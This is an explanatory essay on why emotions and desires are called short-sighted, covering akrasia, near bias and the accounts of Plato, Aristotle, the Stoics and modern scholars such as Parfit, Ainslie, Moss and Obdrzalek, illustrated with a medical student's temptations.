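# The short-sightedness of emotions and desires, and what it means for long-term planning

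## What does it mean to call an emotion or a desire short-sighted?

Philosophers and psychologists call an emotion or a desire short-sighted when it ignores consequences because they come later, or for that reason gives them less weight than the person's considered judgement does. The complaint is at least as old as Plato. It is usually meant to explain why people abandon plans they still think are good, as when they stop saving, drop out of a training course or go back to drinking.

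Whether an emotion or desire is short-sighted depends on the person's own judgement on reflection, not on the judgement of an onlooker with different values. A short-sighted emotion or desire must also give a later good less weight simply because it comes later. Later goods are often less certain, and it is reasonable to allow for that. According to *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984), on all plausible theories of self-interest we should discount for uncertainty but not for mere remoteness.

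### A student with two temptations

A student is in the second year of a four-year medical course. She wants to be a doctor, and she has thought about what she has to give up for the course and judges it worthwhile. On Monday she hears about a party on Thursday evening and decides to revise for an anatomy exam that evening instead. At eight o'clock on Thursday, she wants to go to the party. Some weeks later, a lecturer ridicules her answer in front of the whole year, and with her face still burning she is tempted to walk straight to the office and resign her place.

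Her wish to go to the party is a desire, and her humiliation is an emotion. Both conflict with her plan, a series of steps she settled on in advance. She would never choose many of these steps for their own sake, and they benefit her only if she takes most of them. Missing one evening does little harm, but there is a party every week, so the desire could make her miss too many. The humiliation could end the plan at once by leading her to resign.

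### The basic terms

To desire something is to tend to act, feel and think in certain ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a woman who wants tea will typically make some, feel the lack of it until she does, and keep thinking about it. The entry also distinguishes occurrent desires, which are playing some role in the mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. The student's wish to be a doctor is a standing desire for most of the day, but it is still a desire, so calling desires short-sighted cannot mean that every desire is only about tonight.

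Greek authors had a narrower word, *epithumia*, for the kind of desire they distrusted. It is usually translated as "appetite". The historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji notes in *Emotion as Cognitive and its Therapy* that Plato in places contrasts *epithumia*, which aims at pleasure, with *boulēsis*, which aims at what is good. In these terms, the student has an appetite for the party and a reasoned wish to become a doctor.

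Theorists have no agreed definition of emotion, but they largely agree on what a typical episode contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists an evaluation, a bodily change, a feeling, an expression, a tendency to act in some way and a shift of attention. The student in the lecture theatre thinks she has lost the respect of her year, and her heart races. She feels awful, looks down, wants to get out and can think of nothing else. The older word "passion" translates the Greek *pathos* by way of Latin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient, Medieval and Renaissance Theories of the Emotions* reports that Cicero preferred *perturbatio* and Seneca *affectus*, while other Romans chose *passio*, which conveys the idea of undergoing something. Sorabji avoids "passion" as a translation of *pathos* because the English word now suggests only very strong emotions.

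Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the philosopher Donald Davidson's definition, which has three conditions: the agent does one thing intentionally, believes she could do another, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. A student who dances until two while thinking she ought to be revising meets all three.

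Akrasia and short-sightedness often coincide, but they are different failings. Suppose that by nine o'clock the student has come to think the party is the better choice. She no longer acts against her judgement, but she may well be short-sighted by the standard of what she thinks whenever she considers the course as a whole. J. L. Austin gives a possible example of akrasia without short-sightedness. He described helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream bombe that had been cut into one portion per diner. He may have gone against his principles, but he did so "with calm and even with finesse", and nothing in the story depends on what happens later.

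Temporal neutrality is the principle that the timing of a good or evil does not in itself affect how much it should count. Near bias is the most common violation of this principle. A near-biased person prefers a good sooner, or an evil later, merely because of when it comes. The word "bias" need not imply criticism, and *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* uses it purely descriptively.

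Parfit's imaginary character Proximus shows why near bias needs a separate term. He cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer, and he will knowingly postpone a pain even if that makes it worse. He knows the facts, thinks clearly, and doesn't regret his attitude. Because he endorses his inclination on reflection, he is near-biased but not short-sighted by the definition above. Whether he is irrational is a separate and disputed question.

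### Four charges

Someone who calls a feeling short-sighted may have any of four complaints in mind. We can call them blindness, shrinkage, reversal and haste.

A feeling is blind when later consequences play no part in it at all. Jon Elster's *Myopia and Foresight* describes a limiting case: an earthworm checks the places around it and moves if it finds one more humid than its own. It cannot misjudge a later state, because it does not consider later states. The student's shame may be like this. It is about the laughter, the lecturer and the way out, and her working life as a doctor has no part in it, not even a small one. But a person with a blind feeling can still consider the future. The student may think of her degree, weigh it against the shame, and stay in her seat. A blind feeling can even lead to a good long-term choice when the most agreeable next step is also the best one in the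 long run, as it is for a student who loves anatomy.

Shrinkage means taking a later consequence into account but giving it too little weight. On Thursday evening the student has the exam clearly in mind but thinks it will lose her only a few marks, which she can make up at Easter. Whenever she thinks calmly about the course, she rates the exam much higher. Plato explains this failing by a comparison with eyesight, in which near pleasures look larger than distant ones of the same size. Shrinkage rules out blindness to the same consequence at the same moment, because she can't underrate a consequence without having it in mind. It does not require haste, since she may reach her low estimate after half an hour's thought. It also does not have to lead to reversal. If she took the same tenth off the value of everything for each month of delay, she would undervalue her degree on every day of the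 course, but the passing of time alone would never switch her ranking of two options.

We can identify a reversal only by comparing a person's preferences at two different times. On Monday the student ranks Thursday's revision above Thursday's party, but on Thursday she ranks the party higher, though she has learnt nothing new in between. Parfit gives the example of deciding that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg, because he prefers a moment's agony to the long discomfort of easing it off. When the moment comes, he changes his mind. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Motivation must be Momentary* (2006), likewise describes preferences that shift "as a function only of time".

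A reversal can happen without misjudging the later good. The student's view of what the exam is worth can stay the same all week while the party grows more attractive. She can also reverse slowly, while looking at her timetable. The temptation to resign is not a reversal in this sense, because the humiliation was unexpected and brought new information, some of which may bear on whether to stay.

A person is hasty when she acts before she has weighed the plan. The student has signed the form and reached the office counter without first asking herself what would happen to the two years she has nearly finished. If she had asked, she might have given them their full value. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on emotion has a starker example, in which someone in a burning house panics, doesn't listen to the fireman and heads for the closest door. The person dies because that door leads to the only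 part of the house with no exit. Nothing in this case suggests that the victim cared too little about surviving.

In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, Van Baal, Walasek and colleagues argue that impulsivity is a lack of reflection on one's choices, not a lack of concern with the future. They point out that people sometimes choose the larger, later reward on impulse. The student, for example, might in the same heated moment sign up for three extra years of research training to prove herself to the lecturer.

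Scientists as well as moralists have conflated these charges. In the standard experiment, people choose repeatedly between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and researchers use the choices to estimate how steeply each person discounts the future. Many then describe steep discounters as impulsive. Van Baal and colleagues trace this habit largely to a 1975 paper in which Ainslie used "impulsiveness" to mean preference reversals and allowed that there is often good reason to take the sooner reward. Later authors applied the word to steepness itself. The single number they commonly report combines steepness with the bend in the curve that produces reversals, so in the terms used here, they described a mixture of shrinkage and reversal as haste.

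This argument is about concepts, and a researcher could answer it by defining "impulsive" as choosing the sooner reward. Several of the articles that van Baal and colleagues quote define it this way. On that definition, the word does not indicate whether the person stopped to think. An observer who sees the student at the party is in much the same position as the experimenter. He would have to know what she preferred on Monday, whether she thought of the exam, how much it seemed to matter and how long she took to decide. The answers also matter in practice, because a reminder about the exam might help a student who had forgotten it but would not help one who had it in mind all along and gave it little weight.

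### Brief feelings and feelings about the future

How far ahead an emotion reaches is a separate matter from how long it lasts, so a brief emotion need not be short-sighted. Emotions "tend to have a short half-life", as Elster (2007) writes in *Explaining Social Behavior*, though grief is a familiar exception. But a gut feeling of guilt that lasts only seconds can help someone resist the temptation to cheat, which serves a long-term goal. The student might feel such a pang on the doorstep of the party and go home to her books. She might also resent the lecturer for the rest of the year without thinking beyond their next encounter.

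A feeling's brevity does harm when a person acts hastily and cannot undo the act after the feeling passes. The student's shame may be gone by Saturday, but if she has resigned, she will have lost her place.

Fear and hope, at least, may seem far-sighted, since they are about the future. In Plato's *Laches* and *Protagoras*, as Sorabji reports, fear is the expectation of impending evil, and Aristotle defines it as distress at the appearance of such an evil. The Stoics, in Cicero's account, recognised four basic emotions. Distress and delight concern a present evil or good, while fear and desire concern a future one.

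An emotion can be about the future, though, and still concern only a small part of it. The student dreads facing the same lecturer again on Tuesday, so she resigns. Her fear is only about that day, although the loss will last for decades. Hope can be just as narrow. Aristotle holds that anger brings a pleasure that comes from the hope of revenge, and someone may look forward to revenge without considering the harm that will follow.

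Dread also makes near bias hard to detect, because it makes people want to get unpleasant things over with. Parfit imagines a course of treatment that will be half as painful if he waits a year for new equipment. Suppose he also cares half as much about pain a year away as about pain now. The pain of the postponed treatment then matters to him only a quarter as much as the pain of the immediate one. He may still choose the more painful treatment now, because waiting would mean a year of dread. An observer would conclude that he has no bias towards the near.

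### Who held what

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly takes the worse course, and explains apparent cases as mistakes about the size of near and distant pleasures. Plato's *Republic* divides the soul and sets appetite against reason. Aristotle says in *On the Soul* that mind leads us to hold back because of the future, while appetite follows what is at hand. The Stoics considered the emotions false judgements of value and wanted to be rid of them. The Epicureans held that pleasure is the good and asked which pleasures are best over a whole life. David Hume regretted his own inclination to the present good as a "natural infirmity", but denied that preferring a lesser good to a greater one is contrary to reason. Henry Sidgwick held that reason requires an impartial concern for all parts of one's life, and John Rawls agreed, as *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward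 the Future* recounts. Parfit asked whether someone who cares chiefly about himself is entitled to make that claim. Ainslie attributed broken resolutions to the way a reward's value climbs as it gets close. Drawing on patients with damage to the front of the brain, the neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued that people who lose certain emotional responses become worse at decisions that require waiting.

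## Do near pleasures look larger than they are?

The comparison between near pleasures and near objects comes from Plato's *Protagoras*. In this dialogue, Socrates argues that someone who takes a near pleasure and suffers too much for it later has misjudged its size. Most people believe that a man can know what is best and still not do it, because anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear gets the better of him. Socrates says they think of knowledge as a slave, "dragged about by any other force" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). He and Protagoras, a sophist (a paid teacher of wisdom), both reject this view of knowledge. Socrates denies that anyone ever knowingly fails to do what is best.

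### The argument of the *Protagoras*

Socrates first asks why the many call some pleasures bad, such as those of food, drink and sex. They object to the disease and poverty that come later, which bring pain and rule out other pleasures, and not to the enjoyment itself. He then asks why they call some painful things good, such as military service, surgery and starvation diets. They value these for the health, safety and wealth that result. Socrates challenges the many to name any reason for valuing health or wealth other than pleasure and relief from pain, and Protagoras agrees that they could not. The many are therefore committed to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil.

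This commitment allows Socrates to replace "pleasure" with "the good". The many say that a man does something he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him. If pleasure is the good, then the good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good was worth the bad. It cannot have been, or the man would have made no mistake. The good can fail to be worth the bad only if it is smaller or fewer in number. So "being overcome" means accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

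Scholars disagree about what is absurd here. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, finds a contradiction. If good things overcome the man, his action must contain more good than bad, but if he has made a mistake, it must contain more bad than good. Gregory Vlastos thought the many had described something psychologically impossible, since nobody would knowingly choose the smaller of two goods. Wolfsdorf's reading fits the order of the text better, because Socrates claims only several pages later that nobody willingly does what is bad. But the contradiction arises only if whatever overcomes the man must be worth more. The many could answer that a pleasure may overcome someone by its force without being worth more.

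Socrates next considers the objection that an immediate pleasure is very different from a later one. He replies that they can differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain. A person choosing between them should, like someone skilled at weighing, put all the pleasures and pains on the scales, near and far, and see which side is heavier. In Lamb's translation the weigher also puts in "the nearness and the remoteness", as if nearness had a weight of its own. Wolfsdorf takes the Greek to mean the near and distant pleasures and pains themselves, which fits Socrates' reply better. The many accept this reply, and with it a form of temporal neutrality.

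If timing makes no difference to value, Socrates needs another explanation for why people so often choose the near pleasure and regret it. He points out that the same object looks larger, and the same sound seems louder, from close by than from far away. If our welfare depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones, anyone who went by looks alone would keep changing his mind and regretting his choices. He would need an art of measurement to save him from "the power of appearance". If the many are right that our welfare depends on choosing the greater pleasure, we need to measure pleasures and pains too. Measurement is a kind of knowledge, and people who choose wrongly lack it, so Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

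He then extends the claim to belief, arguing that nobody who knows or even thinks that a better action is available will do the worse one.

### The same two pleasures from two distances

A simple example with made-up figures shows how the error Plato describes would work. Suppose the medical student can afford only one of two outings, a dinner on the 10th of the month or a concert on the 15th. She would enjoy the concert twice as much, so we can give the pleasure of the dinner a true size of 10 and that of the concert 20. Suppose also that apparent size shrinks with distance in time roughly as it does with distance in space, so we divide the true size by the number of days still to go to get the apparent size.

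| When she makes the estimate | Dinner | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the dinner | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 |
| Five days before the dinner | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 |
| Two days before the dinner | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 20 ÷ 7 = 2.86 |

Ten days before the dinner, she ranks the concert higher, though by less than she should. Five days before, she cannot choose between them. Two days before, the dinner looks far better, and she books a table. On the 15th, when her friends leave for the concert, the dinner is five days behind her and looks small again, so she regrets her choice. She would not have switched if each day of delay had reduced the apparent value of a pleasure by the same fraction.

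At each point she prefers what looks larger to her. Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage*, describes the same pattern in three stages. A person has a true belief about what is better, gives it up when the immediate pleasure appears, and returns to it soon after acting. In our earlier terms, Socrates holds that shrinkage causes the reversal. Obdrzalek (2023), in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras*, points out that the student overvalues dinners only when they are close, whereas someone who is merely self-indulgent overvalues them all the time.

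Socrates' account rules out akrasia in Davidson's sense. He would have to say that the student who dances until two has stopped thinking she ought to be revising, at least while she is dancing. Terry Penner and others soften this by allowing that she might change her mind several times in a few minutes, always acting on the belief she holds at that moment.

Rachel Singpurwalla objects that people feel torn while they are doing the wrong thing, and blame themselves for it. Obdrzalek replies that the blame still makes sense, because they can regret having let an appearance fool them. This explains how the student feels on Friday morning, but not how someone can pour a third drink while thinking that he should not. Obdrzalek concedes that Socrates may not fully account for that experience.

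### The art of measurement

A near pleasure may still look larger to a person who has the art of measurement. Socrates says only that measuring takes away the appearance's authority. Storey compares Plato's *Crito*, which uses the same Greek word for what an escape from prison would do to a court's verdict. The verdict would still exist but have no force. Similarly, an oar half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

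Obdrzalek divides the cure into two steps. In the first, a person works out the true sizes of the two pleasures. In the second, she sees that these differ from how large the pleasures look, and stops believing the appearance. In the example, the student could correct her estimates two days before the dinner by multiplying each one by the number of days until the event. The dinner would then come to 5 × 2, or 10, and the concert to 2.86 × 7, or about 20.

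In real life the student doesn't know the formula, and this is a serious gap in the proposal. Someone who wrongly thinks a nearby horse is bigger than a distant one can measure both with a stick, but nobody can do this with two pleasures that don't exist yet. Socrates doesn't say yet what the art consists in. Obdrzalek suggests putting ourselves in the same mental relation to both pleasures. For example, the student could ask how much she would enjoy the dinner if it were tonight, and then ask the same about the concert.

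Storey thinks this sort of comparison is too narrow. He takes the art of measurement to be practical wisdom, which includes understanding why health or wealth is worth having. A person who lacked that understanding would not know what to measure. Which of them is right depends on what goes wrong when people choose the near pleasure.

### Did Plato believe it himself?

Many scholars think that Socrates does not accept hedonism in the *Protagoras* but borrows it from ordinary people for the sake of argument. Obdrzalek finds in Michael Dyson and Giovanni Ferrari a reading on which he also borrows the idea that people choose badly because near pleasures look larger than they are. On this reading, Socrates is telling hedonists that they have no other way to explain bad choices, and that if the explanation is poor, the difficulty is theirs.

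Plato returned to the comparison with eyesight in a later dialogue, the *Philebus* (41a–42c). Socrates says there that distance distorts how large pleasures and pains appear, just as it does with things we see, and that we should cut off as false the amount by which a pleasure appears larger than it is. Obdrzalek sees no reason to think he is only humouring an opponent here. She adds that the borrowed-view reading would undermine the *Protagoras* itself, where Socrates goes on to use his denial of akrasia to argue that courage is a kind of wisdom. He could hardly rest that argument on an explanation he thought absurd.

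In the *Philebus*, Plato discusses two distortions together. Pleasures look different depending on how far away they are, and they look larger beside pains. Sylvain Delcomminette has argued that the passage concerns only the comparison with pain, not distance in time, but Obdrzalek calls this a minority view. On the more common reading, the passage is good evidence that Plato himself thought nearness distorts our estimates of pleasure. It doesn't show that he thought pleasure was the only good, or that every case of giving in to temptation is a mistake of this kind.

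The dialogues also differ in where they place the error: in the *Protagoras* the person ends up with a false belief, while in the *Philebus* Socrates says that the pleasure itself is false. He means the pleasure of looking forward to something, which comes with a picture in the soul, as when a man sees himself enjoying heaps of gold. Someone who enjoys the picture too much will misjudge how much he will enjoy the gold.

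Plato also became less confident about the cure. O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, finds that in the *Philebus* he recognises limits to how accurately anyone can anticipate pleasures from a given point in life. On her reading, he grew suspicious of certain kinds of pleasure, though not of pleasure in general, and more aware of how hard it is to get into a good position to judge them.

### Why should nearness enlarge a pleasure?

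A close object takes up more of the visual field, which helps explain why we may overestimate its size. Daniel Devereux pointed out that nothing similar seems to happen with time, unless our desires cause the distortion. A dinner two days away doesn't take up more of any sense organ than a concert a week away.

Obdrzalek rules out several explanations of why people choose the nearer pleasure. If they do so to avoid the wait, or because the later pleasure may never come, they may be choosing sensibly, and Socrates would have no error to explain. If they care about nearness for its own sake, measuring the pleasures would not help them. It may also be hard to compare eating now with illness later. That would explain why people make mistakes, but not why those mistakes regularly favour the near pleasure.

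Obdrzalek finds what she calls the traditional reading in Michael Frede, Terence Irwin and Penner. On this reading, people accept the false appearance that near pleasures are larger than they are, and so miscalculate. This is close to what Socrates says, since he calls the failing ignorance and prescribes measurement. It also fits his definition of fear as an expectation of evil, from which Storey infers that Socrates thinks all passions follow a person's beliefs about what is good and bad.

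This reading does not explain why the miscalculation goes in one direction. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith imagine a man who, after an enormous meal, turns down a chocolate tart for the sake of his health, but eats it a little later. They argue that if he has learnt nothing new, a mere miscalculation would be hopelessly arbitrary. Obdrzalek answers that he has learnt something, because he is no longer full and can now expect to enjoy the tart. The example therefore fails, but a defender of the traditional reading still has to explain the one-sided error by saying that people are simply made this way.

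Devereux, Brickhouse and Smith, and Singpurwalla think that Socrates must be relying on non-rational desires, which arise independently of a person's reasoned view of what is good. On their account, the student's desire for dinner grows as the meal approaches and makes it look better than it is. This matches the common experience of shopping for food while hungry. The account may also explain why people feel torn.

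Obdrzalek argues that this answer replaces one puzzle with two: why nearness strengthens the desire, and why wanting something more should make us expect more pleasure from it. Singpurwalla avoids the second puzzle by treating the desire as a belief, based on appearances, that the near pleasure is better. But a belief that the dinner is better cannot explain why the student holds that belief. On her account, people also act on one belief while holding the opposite one, which Socrates says is impossible. Singpurwalla concedes that the text does not directly support the appeal to non-rational desires.

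Brickhouse and Smith's view faces a further difficulty. They hold that the art of measurement cannot exist alongside strong non-rational desires. If so, something else would have to remove those desires before anyone could measure, and it would deserve the credit for saving our lives instead of measurement.

**A failure to compare different kinds of good.** Storey begins from Socrates' own examples, in which people choose between pleasures such as food, drink and sex and longer-term goods such as health, wealth and power. Anyone can see why a good meal is attractive. Most people believe that health is good too, but they have never worked out why, so their belief gives way easily. They have no common scale for the two. In Storey's view they fail to measure at all, rather than measuring badly, and whatever grabs their attention may determine their choice. A soldier who sees a sword coming at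 him may run, because the danger crowds out the thought that running is dishonourable. Once he is safe, that thought returns and he is ashamed.

Storey's account explains why a true belief might be lost just when it is needed, and why understanding would help to preserve it. It fits less well with Socrates' discussion of near and far. By then the many have already agreed that pleasure is the only good, so they have a common scale, and Socrates describes the art they need as the study of excess, deficiency and equality. As Obdrzalek objects, if their only mistake were not seeing that health matters for the sake of pleasure, Socrates would not have needed to go on to discuss size. Storey's account also gives little help with the dinner and the concert, since the student values both for the pleasure they give.

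**A more vivid picture.** In Obdrzalek's own explanation, neither pleasure exists when the person chooses, so what looks too large must be a mental picture of the pleasure. She draws on psychologists who have found that people represent near events in concrete detail and distant ones more abstractly. The student can imagine the restaurant, the food and who will sit next to her, while the concert is just "a concert". The detailed picture gives the student more pleasure in advance. She overestimates the dinner because she uses that pleasure to judge how much she will enjoy it.

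Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for the direction of the error, and it does so without appealing to non-rational desires. It has some support in the *Philebus*, where the pleasure of looking forward to something depends on picturing it. But Plato never says that we picture near pleasures more vividly, and Obdrzalek presents her account as speculation about what he could have said. It also leaves some facts unexplained, such as why we would picture a near event in more detail than a later one when we know just as much about both. Parfit argued that vividness could account for only part of people's preference for the near.

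Storey's point about different kinds of good can complement hers. Before picturing the illness that may follow years of heavy drinking, a person must reason from the drink to the illness. Obdrzalek accepts that this may be why people seldom feel the later pain in advance.

Scholars also disagree about whether the illusion comes from distance in time or from pleasure itself. Storey, in *Mere Appearances*, holds that bodily pleasures are deceptive by nature and appear good even when they are harmful. O'Reilly attributes a similar view to Jessica Moss, but argues that the illusion comes from the person's position in time. Socrates' examples in the *Protagoras* support Storey, since nearly all of them are bodily, but his comparison with sight supports O'Reilly, since anything looks smaller from further away. The disagreement affects the remedy. If O'Reilly is right, the student can trust her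 estimate of a dinner as long as she judges it from the same distance in time as the concert.

### One sweet now or two later

Obdrzalek raises the hardest case for Socrates with the marshmallow experiments, in which young children could have one sweet at once or two if they waited fifteen minutes. On Socrates' account, a child who eats the single sweet must believe that it will give more pleasure than two would. This is hard to accept, because many of the children struggled to hold out, which suggests that they knew two sweets were better. Obdrzalek notices that even scholars who discuss the passage tend to soften the claim Socrates needs, that the near pleasure seems larger, and write instead that it seems more "valuable" or "important".

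There is some evidence that people make this error. In a study that Obdrzalek reports, Karim Kassam, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people how happy they would be to receive $20 now, and how happy they would be at various later dates to receive $20 on those dates. People consistently predicted that they would be happier receiving the money now. Because they were predicting their happiness and not choosing between sums, their answers cannot simply reflect a preference for having money sooner. A delay of one day accounted for 43% of the total drop in predicted happiness.

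However, the sums were equal, so the study shows that nearness raises people's estimates, but not that it raises them enough to make one sweet seem better than two. Obdrzalek knows of no study of such predictions over delays as short as fifteen minutes, though she suggests that a quarter of an hour may feel like an eternity to a small child. Socrates' explanation is more believable when the later good is years away and hard to picture, as good health at seventy is for a student, than when both pleasures are of the same familiar kind and only minutes apart.

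O'Reilly describes a woman who craves something sweet while reading in her office. Telling her that there will be sweet things after dinner does not help, because she wants the pleasure of eating something sweet now. O'Reilly thinks Socrates can allow for such cravings, because being close to a pleasure distorts our judgement of its value and measurement corrects the distortion. But the woman may already know that she would enjoy dessert more than the chocolate in the fridge, and that eating the chocolate would spoil dessert. If she still believes this as she opens the fridge, she has not misjudged which pleasure is larger.

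## Is it a separate part of the mind that fails to look ahead?

In the *Republic*, Plato explains people like the woman at the fridge by dividing the soul. One part reasons about what is best for her as a whole, and another just wants something sweet. Aristotle kept a version of this division and added an explanation of what the desiring part fails to see. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, rejected the division. He held that an adult has a single rational mind and that an emotion is a bad judgment made by the whole of it.

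### Plato's thirsty man

Plato's argument for dividing the soul starts from the principle that the same thing cannot act in contrary ways towards the same object at the same time and with the same part of itself. An archer can push and pull a bow at once because one hand pushes while the other pulls. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Socrates applies the principle to people who are thirsty but unwilling to drink. Something in them urges them to drink and something else forbids it, so he concludes that the soul must have at least two parts. The forbidding comes from reason, he says, and the urging "from passion and disease". He then adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger.

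The argument works only if thirst is a very simple desire. According to Socrates, thirst in itself is for drink, not for much drink or little, or for good drink. If it were for good drink, it would already include a view about what is good, and the same part of the soul might both urge and forbid drinking. Plato's thirst therefore includes no thought of later consequences, such as being ill tomorrow, whereas the people in the *Protagoras* foresee them but underrate them. Plato writes that reason ought to rule because it is wise and "has the care of the whole soul". "Care" is Benjamin Jowett's translation of the Greek word *promētheia*, which means forethought.

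A conflict between two desires doesn't show that one looks ahead and the other doesn't. A student torn between medicine and music has two long-term aims, and a man who is thirsty and sleepy has two short-term ones. Plato's appetitive part doesn't always ignore the future, either. In Book IX, Socrates calls it the money-loving part, because people need money to satisfy their appetites for food, drink and sex. Someone who loves money may save for decades. Plato's argument shows at most that people have more than one source of motivation. He needs a further reason to think that one of these looks ahead and another doesn't.

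Book X comes closer to giving one. Socrates describes people who measure an object and still see it as larger or smaller than their measurement. He applies the principle about conflict again and infers that the part of the soul that accepts the appearance cannot be the part that trusts the measurement. In the *Protagoras*, a person who had measured two pleasures stopped believing the appearance, but here an inferior part of the soul goes on accepting it. A divided person could therefore know which of two pleasures is greater and still feel drawn to the smaller one.

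### Aristotle on appetite and the future

Aristotle says in *On the Soul* that reason and appetite can conflict only in creatures with a sense of time. To someone moved by appetite, he says, a pleasure within reach seems "both pleasant and good, without condition in either case" (trans. J. Smith), because that person fails to look at what is further off.

A sense of time cannot be the whole explanation, because some animals have one too. They remember things, which requires perceiving that those things happened earlier. Bowin, in *Aristotle on the Perception and Cognition of Time*, points out that nobody strictly perceives the future, so Aristotle must mean that we form images of what is to come. Nearly all animals have images of some kind, but only those that can calculate can combine several images into one and judge by a single standard which course is better. Bowin suggests that this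 ability also gives us units of time, such as days and months, which a farmer needs to decide how long to wait before harvesting. Aristotle's remark about a single standard doesn't mention time, so this part of the reading is conjecture. If Bowin is right, people look ahead by reasoning with images, and appetite cannot do this because it relies on the simpler images that humans share with other animals.

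### Akrasia as an illusion that persists

Moss (2009), in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, uses Aristotle's remarks about perception to explain how appetite overcomes judgement. Aristotle calls the capacity for receiving appearances *phantasia*. The sun appears to be a foot across, even to someone who believes that it is larger than the inhabited earth. Moss argues that appetite depends on an appearance of this kind. For example, a third slice of cake appears good to a woman who judges that she should not eat it. Her judgement gives her a reasoned wish to abstain, while the appearance gives her a conflicting appetite to eat.

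On Moss's reading, the cake appears good "without condition" because the non-rational part of the mind fails to notice anything that counts against the pleasure, including its later effects, just as the appearance of the sun leaves out how far away it is. She thinks it would credit this part with too much to say that it has considered the future and got it wrong. Aristotle's appetite, like Plato's thirst, does not take later consequences into account at all, rather than giving them too little weight.

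It would be very odd to act on an appearance while fully aware that it is false. In his work on dreams, Aristotle describes feverish people who see animals in the lines on a wall. Those who are slightly ill realise the appearance is false, but those who are very ill move in response to it. Moss says that nobody swats at cracks in a wall while knowing that they only look like animals. Aristotle thinks emotions and appetites have similar effects. A frightened coward takes a stranger for an enemy because of a slight resemblance, and someone in love takes a stranger for the beloved. In *On the Soul*, he says that emotion, illness or sleep can "cover over" a person's intellect.

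Moss combines these passages into a sequence. At first the woman judges that she should leave the cake and wants to leave it, although it still looks good to her. Her appetite is also a bodily condition, and when it becomes strong enough it prevents her intellect from contradicting the appearance that the cake is good. Her wish to abstain depended on her judgement, so she loses the wish as well. Nothing in her now opposes the appetite, so she eats the cake, though she never comes to believe that eating it is good.

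This reading helps explain a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VII.3) that has long puzzled scholars. Aristotle usually describes akrasia as a struggle between desires, but in this chapter he says that the akratic person is in a way ignorant. He compares her to people who are asleep, mad or drunk, who in a sense have their knowledge and in a sense don't. A drunk man can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles without understanding them. W. D. Ross complained that this account leaves no room for a moral struggle. Moss answers that the struggle comes first and ignorance ends it. Her reading also makes sense of Aristotle's remark that people recover from akratic ignorance as they sober up or wake, and that we should ask students of nature how this happens.

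Aristotle recognises another kind of akratic person, who is hasty in the sense used earlier. This person never struggles because he follows the appearance without waiting to reason. Aristotle says that melancholic people are especially prone to this haste, and elsewhere that they experience unusually lively appearances. Moss takes the link between haste and lively appearances as support for her view.

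Moss admits that the chapter is not an easy fit, because it barely mentions *phantasia* and never mentions false appearances. It also gives the appetite some reasoning to rely on, namely that everything sweet is pleasant and this is sweet. An appetite that relies on reasoning should therefore disable itself when it disables the intellect. Moss replies that an appearance can outlast the belief that first prompted it, just as a child whose father tells him there is cake in the cupboard can still find it after his father has fallen asleep.

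The comparison with the wall has a more serious problem. Unlike the cracks, which look like animals, the cake looks good, and for Aristotle anything that looks good already attracts us. The attraction might be stronger than the woman's wish, even while she knows that the cake is bad for her. David Hume imagined a man hanging over a precipice in an iron cage, who trembles although he knows that he is safe. Moss allows that Aristotle may have overlooked this possibility. She also accepts that his account doesn't apply to people who calmly act against their judgement, as Austin did with his ice cream, so it doesn't explain what the woman at the fridge does if she feels only a mild craving.

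### Chrysippus and the single mind

Chrysippus thought that anyone with an emotion makes two judgements: that something good or bad is at hand, and that it is appropriate to react in a certain way. "At hand" covers both the present and the future. Each of the four basic Stoic emotions combines these judgements differently, as Sorabji sets out in *The Emotions as Value Judgements in Chrysippus*:

| Emotion | What the person judges to be at hand | The reaction the person judges appropriate |
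|---|---|---|
| Distress | Something bad in the present | An inner sinking or "contraction" |
| Pleasure | Something good in the present | An inner lift or "expansion" |
| Fear | Something bad in the future | Avoiding it |
| Appetite | Something good in the future | Reaching for it |

The Stoics held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, so by their standards most people's emotions involve false judgements. A man who grieves for a relative, for example, falsely judges that the death is bad for him. But Alcibiades, the Athenian politician, wept because Socrates had shown him that he lacked virtue, which really was bad by Stoic standards. Sorabji thinks Alcibiades' mistake lay in a second judgement, that sinking into distress was the right response. Brown (2006), in *Stoic Psychopathology*, concludes instead that the judgements in an emotion need not be false. The Stoics called them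 weak, meaning that the person holds them without a coherent set of beliefs to keep them in place. On Brown's reading, someone who gives up a sound plan in a moment of emotion may never have firmly grasped why it was sound.

Chrysippus still has to explain why people feel torn. Some ancient authors report that the Stoics said an emotional mind switches between opposed judgements too quickly for the person to notice. Medea, who kills her children to take revenge on their father, Jason, alternates between speaking of her revenge and of the evil she is about to do. On the Stoic account, she thinks first one thing and then the other with her whole mind. Penner similarly suggests that Socrates' akratic changes his mind several times in a few minutes. Rapid switching explains wavering well enough, but it is harder to explain how a person can feel the pull of a drink throughout an evening of refusing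 it.

Chrysippus compared people in the grip of an emotion to people running at full stretch, who cannot stop at will. A runner's own running carries him past the point where he would like to stop, without anyone pushing him. A single mind could lose control of an emotion in the same way. Unlike Plato's example of the thirsty man, the comparison also illustrates how an emotion can continue after the person would prefer to be rid of it. But it doesn't explain why anyone starts to pursue the nearer good.

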